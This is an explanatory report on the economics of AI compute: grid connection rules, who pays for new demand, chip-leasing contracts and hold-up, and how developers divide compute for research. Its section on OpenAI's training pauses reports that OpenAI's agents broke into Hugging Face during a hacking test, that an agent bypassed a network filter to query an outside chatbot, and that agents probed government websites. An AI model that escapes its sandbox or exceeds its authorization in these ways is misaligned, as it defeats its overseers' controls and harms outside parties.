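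These requests hurt other applicants. Utilities spend time studying projects that will never be built, and may plan upgrades that nobody needs. When a project drops out, the studies of projects behind it in the queue may be wrong. PJM also uses forecasts of data-centre demand to decide how much capacity to buy and which lines to plan, so a project counted twice can raise bills before construction starts.

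FERC accepted SPP's deposits as a way to discourage speculation. They may deter people with no money or customer, but they will hardly deter a hyperscaler. In its June order, FERC suggested stronger tests for PJM: payments that rise as a project advances, proof that it is ready to proceed, and disclosure of similar requests elsewhere. ERCOT has proposed a similar disclosure rule in Texas. Disclosure puts almost no burden on an honest developer, but utilities can use it to remove duplicate requests only if they share information with each other.

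Contracts that make it expensive to leave may work better. New England's grid operator and its transmission owners propose to charge large customers for the upgrades they cause, require financial security and impose an exit fee. A developer with five applications would have to drop four early or risk paying for upgrades at all five sites. But a serious project can also fail, for example when its tenant pulls out, and its owner would still owe the money.

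Another remedy is to make customers bring their own generation. New England would require large customers that want firm service to bring new supply. This discourages speculation because building a power plant takes far more commitment than submitting an application. But the plant needs its own grid study. PJM has opened a fast track for large new plants, limited to 10 requests a year, according to Troutman Energy Report's *PJM Proposes Expedited Generator Interconnection Track* (2026). FERC approved the track in June 2026.

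The connection queue matters less for data centres that can accept interruptible service. A grid that is full on a few hot afternoons has spare capacity at most other times, so a data centre that can stop drawing power on those afternoons may not need to wait for a new line. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) already offers such a service for up to seven years while a customer arranges firm supply.

Whether AI companies want interruptible service depends on how often their power would be cut. SPP has also proposed a service that would cut off customers' power completely whenever the local price exceeded $25 per megawatt-hour. At OpenAI's 2025 revenue per gigawatt, a developer would lose about $1,140 of revenue for each megawatt-hour it didn't use. Some training and research can wait, but users expect an answer immediately. Service that stops only in rare emergencies would suit AI companies much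 better.

### Who pays for the new demand

Other customers can pay for a data centre mainly through the price of power-plant capacity and the cost of transmission lines.

In a capacity auction, every successful plant receives the same price, so a small increase in demand can be very expensive. If a region needs 100 GW and the most expensive plant it needs is offered at $100 per megawatt-day, the total cost is $10 million a day. If data centres add 5 GW and the price rises to $150, the total becomes $15.75 million. Only $750,000 of the increase pays for the additional 5 GW. The other $5 million goes to plants that would have been available anyway, and all customers share the cost.

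PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $6.5 billion, or 40 percent, of the $16.4 billion cost of the auction for 2027/2028 to data-centre load. Most of that load was forecast for data centres that didn't exist yet. Data centres pay a share of the higher price only if they open.

Buying capacity early makes sense because power plants take years to build, so an auction held after demand appeared would be too late. High prices are also supposed to attract new plants, but the auction still fell about 6,600 MW short, so customers paid the high price without getting enough capacity.

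PJM has proposed a separate purchase of up to 6,831 MW from new sources, on commitments of up to 15 years. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* reports an average price cap of $555 per megawatt-day, which puts the maximum cost at about $1.4 billion a year. At that cap, 500 MW would cost roughly $100 million a year, or 2 percent of the $5 billion in revenue assumed above. A successful AI company could afford that, but whether it will be charged is in dispute.

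In January 2026, the governors of PJM's states called for the cost of the purchase to fall on electricity suppliers serving new data centres that had neither brought their own capacity nor agreed to have their power interrupted. PJM instead proposed to divide the cost among local utility areas according to their expected growth. FERC feared that using expected growth would miss large customers already included in PJM's baseline forecast, and in September it suspended the purchase until February 2027. However the cost is divided among areas, each state would still decide how much its data centres and households pay.

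Transmission raises the same problem, because customers far from a data centre can pay for part of a line that it needs. PJM spreads half the cost of major regional lines across all its areas in proportion to their demand, and divides the other half according to each area's modelled use of the line. Buckeye Power, an Ohio cooperative, told FERC that roughly 10 GW of growth in Virginia's Dominion area, mostly from data centres, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM, or $1.2 million per megawatt. Buckeye has an interest in showing that the costs are high, because its members help pay for the network.

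SPP proposes to limit this sharing. Customers across the region would fund upgrades for a new connection only up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million in total, whichever is lower. For a 500 MW project, the per-megawatt limit would allow $250 million, so the $25 million cap would apply. The project would pay the rest directly, over up to 40 years.

In March 2026, large technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centres need. The pledge is voluntary, doesn't cover developers that haven't signed, and doesn't change any tariff. Households can't rely on it to dispute a bill. Its promises become enforceable only when a utility contract or a regulator's order contains the same terms.

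### What on-site gas generation avoids

A developer with enough money can build a gas-fired power plant at the data centre. If the site has no grid connection, it doesn't have to wait in the utility's queue or for grid upgrades, and the grid operator can't cut it off in a shortage. But the developer must then provide its own backup, which usually means buying more generators than it needs on a normal day.

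Most developers would prefer to have both an on-site power plant and a grid connection. PJM's old rules made this attractive by letting a customer subtract any amount of on-site generation from the demand used to calculate its transmission charges. But if the generators failed, the site might suddenly draw its full demand from the grid, whose operators hadn't planned for it.

FERC has now accepted a 50 MW limit on how much demand a customer can subtract at one location. A 500 MW data centre with a 500 MW gas plant would therefore pay for 450 MW of ordinary network service, even in a month when it took nothing from the grid. It could avoid much of that charge by choosing one of the new services and limiting what it draws from the grid. The limit doesn't apply to existing on-site generation with a contract in place by 18 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further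 Action on Co-Located Load* (2026), so customers with those contracts keep the old terms until the contracts end.

A developer that generates power on site still needs government approval. A large gas plant needs an air-pollution permit under the Clean Air Act, usually from a state or local agency, and local land-use approval. Some states also require a siting certificate. The gas has to come through a pipeline, and FERC reviews proposals for new interstate ones. The developer avoids waiting for a grid connection but has to wait for permits, turbines and fuel. This can take much less time than waiting for the grid if the site is near an existing pipeline, but opponents can still challenge several of the government's decisions.

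### Do the rules favour large incumbents?

One argument that hyperscalers have an advantage in getting electricity is that they have more money. A hyperscaler can finance a power plant, post security for upgrades and keep paying if a project is late. PJM's proposed capacity purchase would have required electricity suppliers to post $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt, or $750 million for a 500 MW project. A supplier would probably ask the data centre to cover much of that. FERC has questioned the figure, but any large security requirement is easier for Google to meet than for a new cloud company.

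Incumbents also benefit from having signed early. FERC said its June proceedings were not meant to disrupt existing commercial arrangements, and told PJM to allow time for agreements that were nearly complete. This protects investors who relied on the old rules, but it also leaves the easiest connections with whoever signed first. Newcomers face higher upgrade costs and more demanding terms.

A queue that is cheap to join favours large companies too, because they can afford to apply everywhere and keep staff to follow each study, while a small developer with one good site waits behind their duplicate applications. Exit fees and disclosure rules would remove some of those duplicates. Clear deadlines also help a company that has no long relationship with the utility. Interruptible service lets a newcomer that can cut its power use when required connect without waiting for everyone ahead of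 it to get firm supply.

The new rules don't seem to benefit only incumbents, since the Data Center Coalition, whose members include the largest cloud companies, opposed PJM's combined study. Federal law also forbids undue discrimination between customers, which gives a smaller developer grounds to challenge a rule designed to suit its rivals.

The stronger argument is that the rules favour any company with capital and early contracts. CoreWeave, once a newcomer, built one of the largest computing fleets outside the hyperscalers. But the hyperscalers have the most capital and many of the earliest contracts, so these rules will usually help them. Exit fees would reduce the advantage of filing many speculative requests, but they wouldn't free up connections that incumbents already hold. An AI company that can't get its own connection in time has to rent chips from a company that has one, on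 whatever terms that company can get.

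## What can the owner of the chips demand from those who rent them?

Besides rent, a company that leases chips to OpenAI or Anthropic can ask for shares in the developer, a say in where the developer's products run, or a right to end the lease at short notice. What it gets depends largely on how badly each side would do without the other.

Anthropic's contracts are the best documented. Before it began selling shares to the public in November 2026, the company had to describe its obligations in a registration statement, known as an S-1. In the 10 November version, it reported commitments of about $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

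### What a large compute contract contains

In a compute contract, the owner reserves a certain number of chips, or the power to run them, for the developer from a certain date. In return, the developer usually agrees to pay a minimum amount even if it leaves the chips idle, an arrangement known as take-or-pay. The owner can borrow against that promise to build the data centre, while the developer carries the risk that demand falls short. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time.

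Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* compiled the contracts that Anthropic described in October.

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google's TPUs, leased as equipment | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, starting from 2026 | Only on default |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
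| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | On a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | On a serious breach or missed targets |
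| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | On a serious breach or missed targets; most of the deal can also end if Lambda fails to lease a site in time |
| AMD | AMD | Probably over $20 billion | From 2027 | Only if AMD seriously breaches the contract |

Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs that Google and other suppliers will deliver from 2028 to 2031. The total is about $800 billion, though it mixes minimums, ceilings and estimates. The Google and Amazon minimums alone average about $27 billion a year, or 58 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

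Some owners also want exclusivity, which means the developer must rent compute only from them or sell its models only through their cloud. A right of first refusal is milder, since the developer may seek other offers but must let its current provider match them. This still discourages competition, because a rival has little reason to prepare a detailed offer that the current provider can match. A contract may also limit what the developer does with the chips.

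An owner that takes a percentage of the developer's revenue earns more as the developer's sales grow, even if the developer rents no more chips. An owner that buys shares in the developer can attach conditions to the money. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Amazon has accepted a 12 percent cap on its stake in Anthropic, which limits how much control its investment can give it.

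### The hold-up problem

In papers published in 1986 and 1990, the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a theory of incomplete contracts, which leave some cases open. When such a case comes up, the two sides have to bargain, and the side that would lose more if they fail to agree is weaker. In the hold-up problem, one side has made investments that would be worth much less with any other partner, so the other side can demand better terms.

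Suppose a training programme is worth $10 billion to a developer, after rent, if the developer stays with its present provider, but only $7 billion if it moves, because it would have to rewrite software for different chips and wait for a new cluster. When the lease comes up for renewal, the developer would pay up to $3 billion extra to stay. If the provider could immediately rent the chips to someone else at the old rate, and the two had equal bargaining power, they would split the $3 billion, and the provider would get $1.5 billion on top of the old rent.

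Now a second provider offers compatible chips, so the value of moving rises to $9.5 billion. The gap shrinks to $0.5 billion and the extra payment to $0.25 billion. The offer saves the developer $1.25 billion even though it doesn't move.

In general, let *V* be the value to the tenant of staying, *W* the value of moving, *L* the provider's loss if the tenant leaves, and *T* the extra payment the tenant makes to stay. If they agree, the tenant gains *V* − *W* − *T* and the provider gains *L* + *T*. Splitting the gains evenly makes these equal, so *T* = (*V* − *W* − *L*)/2. If *T* is negative, the tenant gets a discount.

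Grossman, Hart and Moore were mainly concerned with investments that never happen because of hold-up. Suppose the developer could spend $1 billion adapting its software to the provider's chips, which would add $1.5 billion of value on those chips and nothing elsewhere. Together, the two companies would gain $0.5 billion. But *V* would rise while *W* stayed the same, so the provider would take half of the $1.5 billion at the next renewal. The developer would keep only $0.75 billion, less than it spent, so it won't invest unless the provider agrees in advance to share the cost.

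If the developer owned the chips, it would keep the full benefit of its investments. But the company that builds and runs the site would then have less reason to make improvements, because the developer could use its ownership to demand a share of the gains. The theory therefore favours giving ownership to whichever side's investments matter more.

A signed contract protects the tenant while it lasts, since the owner can't simply raise an agreed price. Hold-up is a danger when the contract comes up for renewal, when an issue arises that it doesn't cover, and when the tenant needs more chips. The last of these may matter most for a frontier developer. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of its year-end capacity was new. Buying 12 to 18 months ahead, as Anthropic does, gives a developer time to collect rival offers but requires it to guess how much compute it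 will need.

### How Microsoft's hold on OpenAI loosened

For several years Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and it has invested more than $13 billion in the company since 2019. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusivity over new capacity for a right of first refusal. The companies then renegotiated twice, and Microsoft published the main terms (Microsoft, 2025; Microsoft, 2026).

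| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New compute | Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal; OpenAI commits to buy another $250 billion of Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner" |
| Selling OpenAI's models | Access for other companies' software (the API) mostly on Azure only, until AGI | Any product on any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | To 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | To 2032, non-exclusive |
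| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until an expert panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In 2025 Microsoft's exclusive rights depended on when OpenAI reached AGI. A later deal removed that link, so billions of dollars no longer depend on whether the two companies count a model as AGI.

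These changes broadly fit the hold-up model. OpenAI's alternatives had improved, since it was also renting from Oracle and CoreWeave, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in it, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Quartz (2026) relays a report that Microsoft considered suing over the Amazon deal, which some at the company thought infringed its exclusive rights. It didn't sue, and the new terms settled the dispute. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue when it resold them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

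Better alternatives were only part of the cause. In 2025 OpenAI also wanted Microsoft's support for turning its business into a for-profit public benefit corporation, which gave Microsoft something to trade. Microsoft left the negotiation with a stake of roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, and the $250 billion order, which is five times what OpenAI expected to spend on all its compute in 2026. Microsoft gave up much of its control over where OpenAI computes and sells, but it kept a large financial interest and access to the technology.

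### Anthropic's many suppliers

Anthropic has kept its alternatives open by running its models on four families of chips: TPUs, Trainium, Nvidia's and AMD's. This takes extra engineering, but it makes the option of moving work from one supplier to another more valuable. TPUs account for just over half of the roughly $800 billion in contracts and Nvidia chips for just under a third.

A developer finds it harder to leave a chip supplier that also sells the developer's products. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's Claude models to their cloud customers, keep a fee and pass on the rest. These sales made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. If Anthropic had a dispute with Amazon over chips, it might also lose some of the customers who buy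 Claude through Amazon. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies could favour their own models.

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and holds an economic stake of roughly 9 percent. It therefore benefits if Anthropic succeeds, although Amazon's own AI models compete with Claude.

Anthropic is also trying to secure chips separately from cloud services. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and places them in dedicated data centres that other companies run for it. It can then negotiate separately over the building and the hardware, and a landlord that owns only the building can't rent Anthropic's chips to someone else. But Anthropic can't cancel the Broadcom leases if demand falls. Rijo describes $42 billion of Broadcom notes that help cover the rent, with 9 percent interest that is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash.

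### SpaceX, a landlord that competes with its tenant

SpaceX's subsidiary SpaceXAI develops Grok, a rival to Claude. SpaceX disclosed that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre while renting some of the capacity there to Anthropic (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Anthropic was in a weak position when it signed with SpaceX in May 2026. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when it had planned for tenfold growth. It had begun limiting how much its customers could use Claude. SpaceX could supply more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month, and few other owners were likely to have that many to spare.

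The June terms were $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but after three months, either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said "the short term was our request, not Anthropic’s", according to Gizmodo. He also wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". That condition did not appear in the press release, and Euronews (2026) could not confirm that it was in the contract. Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic.

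SpaceX may not need a separate right to reclaim the chips. Once the initial period ends, it can take them back on 90 days' notice without showing that Anthropic did anything wrong, and 90 days is far too little time for Anthropic to get a grid connection for a replacement site. A separate right would add real power only if SpaceX could use it sooner.

By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had expanded their deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. They had also agreed not to give notice of cancellation before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that this moved the earliest exits from early November 2026 to early April and the end of May 2027. Anthropic gained some security, but the agreements still allow cancellation on 90 days' notice after those dates.

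Google, which has a huge fleet of its own chips, negotiated protection against late delivery when it rented more from SpaceX. If SpaceX delivers late, Google can end the contract or take fewer chips at a lower fee, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

### Control, information and the use of chips

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a staff report in January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. These partnerships had by then involved more than $20 billion of investment. The FTC required companies to hand over internal documents, so its staff could describe terms that outsiders had never seen.

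The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained equity, shares of revenue, and rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. Tech Monitor reported that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's own cloud. The deals also transferred intellectual property, discounted compute, and sensitive financial and technical data. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch providers and could affect other companies' access to computing power and skilled engineers.

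The rights to information strengthen an owner's position in the hold-up model. A landlord that knows its tenant's finances and technical plans can estimate how much the tenant would lose by moving, and ask for a payment just below that amount. If the landlord also builds AI models, it may learn about a competitor. Since the FTC's study, Anthropic has said in its S-1 that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms".

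The study described possible harm to competition but did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. Ferguson, an FTC commissioner, voted to publish it and argued that the agency should keep large technology companies from blunting competition by controlling AI innovators, but should not rush to regulate AI. Microsoft has since given up much of the exclusivity that the staff examined. The terms that have become public mostly concern money, sales and information, and give little sign that cloud companies decide what research their tenants do.

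A cloud company can affect research indirectly, however. When it uses chips to run a developer's models for its own customers, the developer may be unable to move those chips to research. By Epoch AI's high estimate, Microsoft was using about 435,000 H100-equivalents this way at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet.

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, pays for the chips that cloud companies use to serve its models, but it may be no freer to reassign them. Epoch AI estimated that these chips made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. In the first half of 2026, at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers, and 48 percent of its revenue came through cloud companies. If those sales needed as much compute per dollar of revenue as the rest, they accounted for at most 13 percent of its compute spending. So the limit on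 Anthropic's research was fairly small.

### Nvidia's influence over the landlords

The companies that rent out chips are customers of the chip designers, chiefly Nvidia. Suppose Nvidia can deliver 100,000 of a new chip in a quarter and has orders for 150,000. It could raise the price until orders matched supply. If it keeps the price lower to preserve long relationships, it must choose which customers wait. At OpenAI's 2025 revenue per megawatt, a three-month delay to 100 megawatts of chips would cost an AI company about $250 million in revenue. A buyer might therefore accept other requests from Nvidia, such as buying its networking equipment, to keep an early place in line.

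Nvidia also has a reason to sell its chips to many different companies. Google and Amazon design competing chips, while many smaller cloud companies depend on Nvidia's. By supplying the smaller companies early, Nvidia can help create chip owners that compete with the hyperscalers and keep buying its products. Two of these companies, Nscale and Lambda, have contracts with Anthropic worth up to about $86 billion.

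Investing in customers is a second way to steer capacity. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Azure services. Reflection AI, a smaller developer that Nvidia has backed, will pay SpaceX $150 million a month for compute through 2029. Constantin (2026) notes in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* that Nvidia is on both sides of the deal, because SpaceX's data centres run on Nvidia chips.

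Such an investment resembles a discount, because some of the money returns to Nvidia through chip sales. It can also change who gets compute, since a developer with Nvidia's money can outbid one without it. The investments are a matter of record, but there is much less evidence about delivery. Nvidia doesn't publish the order in which it fills orders, so outsiders can't check whether companies it has invested in get chips sooner. (Governments also restrict whom it may supply.)

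In-house chips weaken Nvidia's bargaining position by giving its customers an alternative. If Nvidia made Google wait for chips, Google could put more of its work on TPUs, which already supply most of its compute. Anthropic can do the same because its models run on TPUs and Trainium. But a developer that moves from Nvidia to TPUs becomes more dependent on Google, which designs them, and on Broadcom, which leases them out. Nvidia and Google both rely on TSMC's factories, so a shortage there could affect the supply of both companies' chips.

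### Why the landlord also needs the tenant

The $1.5 billion payment in the example depends on the provider being able to replace its tenant at once. If the provider would lose $1 billion while it looked for another tenant, the payment falls to $1 billion. If a competing supplier also makes moving worth $9.5 billion to the tenant, the payment becomes −$0.25 billion, which means the provider has to offer a discount.

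SpaceX could lose far more than that. One month without a tenant would cost it $3.1 billion, more than the whole $3 billion gap in the example. In the third quarter of 2026 a single customer supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5 billion, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. SpaceX itself had also struggled to make full use of Colossus 1 because of mismatched chips and delays in its links to other data centres, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin 2026).

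Amazon depends on Anthropic in a different way, because the Trainium chips that fill its Indiana campus have few other large outside users. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic may have used about 58 percent of all Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025. Amazon could use some of those chips itself, but it would struggle to find another customer as large whose software already runs on them.

A chip shortage makes the owner less dependent on its tenant. In June SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the capacity Anthropic rents "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or to SpaceX's own models. SpaceX had an interest in saying so, because it was arguing that it needn't file the contracts publicly since its business didn't depend on them. But the claim was plausible while developers were competing for chips. An owner with its own AI products may also gain customers if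 its tenant runs short of compute, which would offset some of the lost rent.

SpaceX may come to depend more on Anthropic. Musk said in November that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 GW, though no contract had been announced, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. SpaceX had 1.7 GW at the end of September. If it built another 10 GW for one tenant on 90-day terms, it would bear most of the risk of a slump. Anthropic could hand back the chips within months, but it would still owe Google and Amazon their minimum payments into the 2030s.

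## How does a compute budget decide which AI research gets done?

An AI developer's executives choose its research projects when they divide its chips between customers and R&D, and then between training the next model and testing ideas for later ones. Cloud companies rarely choose projects for the developers that rent their chips. Researchers can think of far more experiments than the chips can run, so many ideas never get a proper test.

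### Where OpenAI's compute went

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. A later Epoch AI analysis projected that R&D compute would cost about $9 billion in 2025, out of a reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion. Spending on R&D compute nearly doubled, but its share of the total fell from about 74 to 55 percent because the rest of the bill, mostly inference, roughly quadrupled.

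Only about a tenth of the R&D money in 2024, some $500 million, went on final training runs, which produce the models a company releases. The most expensive run was probably GPT-4.5's, which Epoch AI thinks used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. At $2 per chip-hour, 60,000 H100s running for 120 days would cost about $350 million. The other nine-tenths paid for experiments at various scales, basic research, models that OpenAI never released, and synthetic data (training material that a model generates).

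These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so their numbers for the last quarter of that year are projections. OpenAI also spread part of its research costs over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two years. If OpenAI meant three, its R&D compute cost $6 billion and the final runs made up only 8 percent of that.

Like OpenAI, two much smaller Chinese developers spent a minority of their R&D compute budgets on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the companies' stock-market filings and found that final runs took 22.6 percent of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on R&D compute, and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably make up a smaller share of the actual operations than of the spending.

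A regulator that counts only final training runs will miss most of the compute used to develop a model. Research leaders also exert most of their influence through the experiments that precede the final run, because those experiments determine which methods it will use.

### How a research team gets chips

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given one of the few public accounts of how a frontier developer divides its chips. In an interview that Business Insider reported in October 2025, he said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the head of applications, Fidji Simo, decide the split between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divide the research portion. A small team handles day-to-day requests by moving chips from projects that are winding down to new ones. Brockman described the process as "pain and suffering", because so many good proposals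 compete for the same chips.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's researchers had to apply to senior executives for computing credits. Current and former employees told the newspaper that projects outside large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, often got no credits or too few to test an idea properly. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, rejected this and said that long-term research still received most of the company's compute. Both accounts could be true if most of that long-term research concerned language models.

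An experiment's size affects whether it gets run. A team with enough compute for one training run at the scale of the best current model could instead run ten experiments at a tenth of that scale, or a thousand at a thousandth. Small experiments let the team try many more ideas, and they work well if the results carry over to larger models.

Some ideas don't scale so predictably. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains that the Transformer, the design nearly all language models use, saves more compute the larger the model is. A small test would understate the value of such an idea. Its supporters would have only weak early evidence to persuade an executive to pay for a large test, while supporters of an idea that does well in small tests can point to those results.

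A bigger budget may make a developer more cautious. Epoch AI suggests that frontier developers may prefer proven recipes because a failed training run costs them so much, while developers with fewer chips have more reason to try riskier methods that could save compute. DeepSeek, for example, developed influential methods for reducing memory use and training costs.

### The 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over four years.

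Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and had found it harder and harder to do its research. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team's compute had never come close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The sources also said OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the 20 percent.

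The wording mattered because it based the pledge on compute OpenAI had already secured, just before its fleet grew very quickly. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. If that was roughly what it had "secured", the pledged fifth came to about 21,000, which would rent for about $360 million a year at $2 an hour each. By the end of 2025, those 21,000 would have been 1.2 percent of OpenAI's fleet. The pledge was larger if it included chips on order, but even then OpenAI could have kept it in full while the safety team's share of compute shrank every year.

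It is harder to tell how much compute safety teams receive now, but OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a new model family, gives one figure. Before the release, OpenAI used about 700,000 A100-equivalent hours on automated red teaming, in which software searches for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The A100 preceded the H100 and has a little under a third of its peak speed, so this was about 220,000 H100-hours. OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 could have supplied that in about eight minutes.

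That figure covers one kind of test for one release. OpenAI also uses compute to train models to refuse dangerous requests and to monitor conversations. It says its safety system for GPT-5.6 ran on more compute than ever, but doesn't give an amount. A safety team's share could be many times larger than the red-teaming figure suggests. Outsiders would need to know two things to check any future pledge: which work counts as safety research, and whether the percentage applies to the compute the developer has when it makes the pledge or to the compute it has each year.

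### When OpenAI stopped its own training

The executives who allocate compute can also withhold it. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models close to release. In this stage of training, a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026).

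A broader pause followed in September. OpenAI reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had bypassed a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run, then said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use in which they operated tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

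OpenAI announced these pauses as its own decisions. Its landlords could also have cut off the chips, but they would have needed grounds in their contracts, while OpenAI could just stop the jobs. OpenAI still has to pay for idle chips under its take-or-pay contracts. At the $50 billion a year it planned to spend on compute in 2026, two weeks of its whole fleet cost about $1.9 billion. The pauses covered only part of that fleet, and OpenAI could use some of the paused chips for customers or other research.

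A developer that pauses alone also gives its rivals time to catch up. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules. The chief scientist helps decide how OpenAI's researchers use their chips, according to Brockman, but has no such say at Google or Anthropic.

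### What universities can study

University researchers face a much tighter limit. Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed measured its effects in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. In 2012 deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, suddenly began to outperform other methods, and access to fast chips became far more valuable. Large technology companies and universities in the world's top 50 then increased their presence at leading AI conferences, while the presence of universities ranked 201 to 500 shrank.

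Ahmed and Wahed compared the conferences with a statistical estimate of how they would have developed without deep learning, which supports the claim that deep learning caused the change. The evidence that compute was the reason is less direct, because they inferred it from the content of the papers and didn't count each university's chips. Companies also had more data and could pay higher salaries, which may also have contributed.

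Besiroglu and colleagues found in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) that teams made up only of academics had become rarer in research that needs a lot of compute, especially research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Academics had instead turned to studying and adapting models that companies had trained and released.

Academics changed what they worked on, but the field as a whole did not necessarily drop any subject, since companies took over much of the expensive work. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao et al., 2025), which reviewed 6,517 papers and surveyed 229 lead authors, found no strong relationship between the amount of compute a paper used and its field or method, though papers that used more compute tended to get more citations. But a survey of published papers can't include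 projects that researchers never started because they lacked chips.

Academics can also do more with a few chips than many people assume. Khandelwal and colleagues, in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), worked out how to reproduce the language model Pythia-1B on four GPUs in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, or nearly three times as many GPU-days. But Pythia-1B has only a billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns, and the largest models have hundreds of times as many.

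Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that universities which rely on free credits from cloud companies may also drift towards research topics that suit the provider's platform. This is plausible, but his article reviews other work and doesn't measure the effect. A better-supported worry is that if only a frontier developer can afford to repeat its own experiments, universities have to take many of its results on trust, unless publicly funded computing closes some of the gap.

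### When compute buys researchers

Until recently, a developer used compute to run experiments and hired people to design them. AI agents can now write the code, find the bugs and run some of the experiments, so the same chips can run both the experiments and the agents that do part of the research staff's work.

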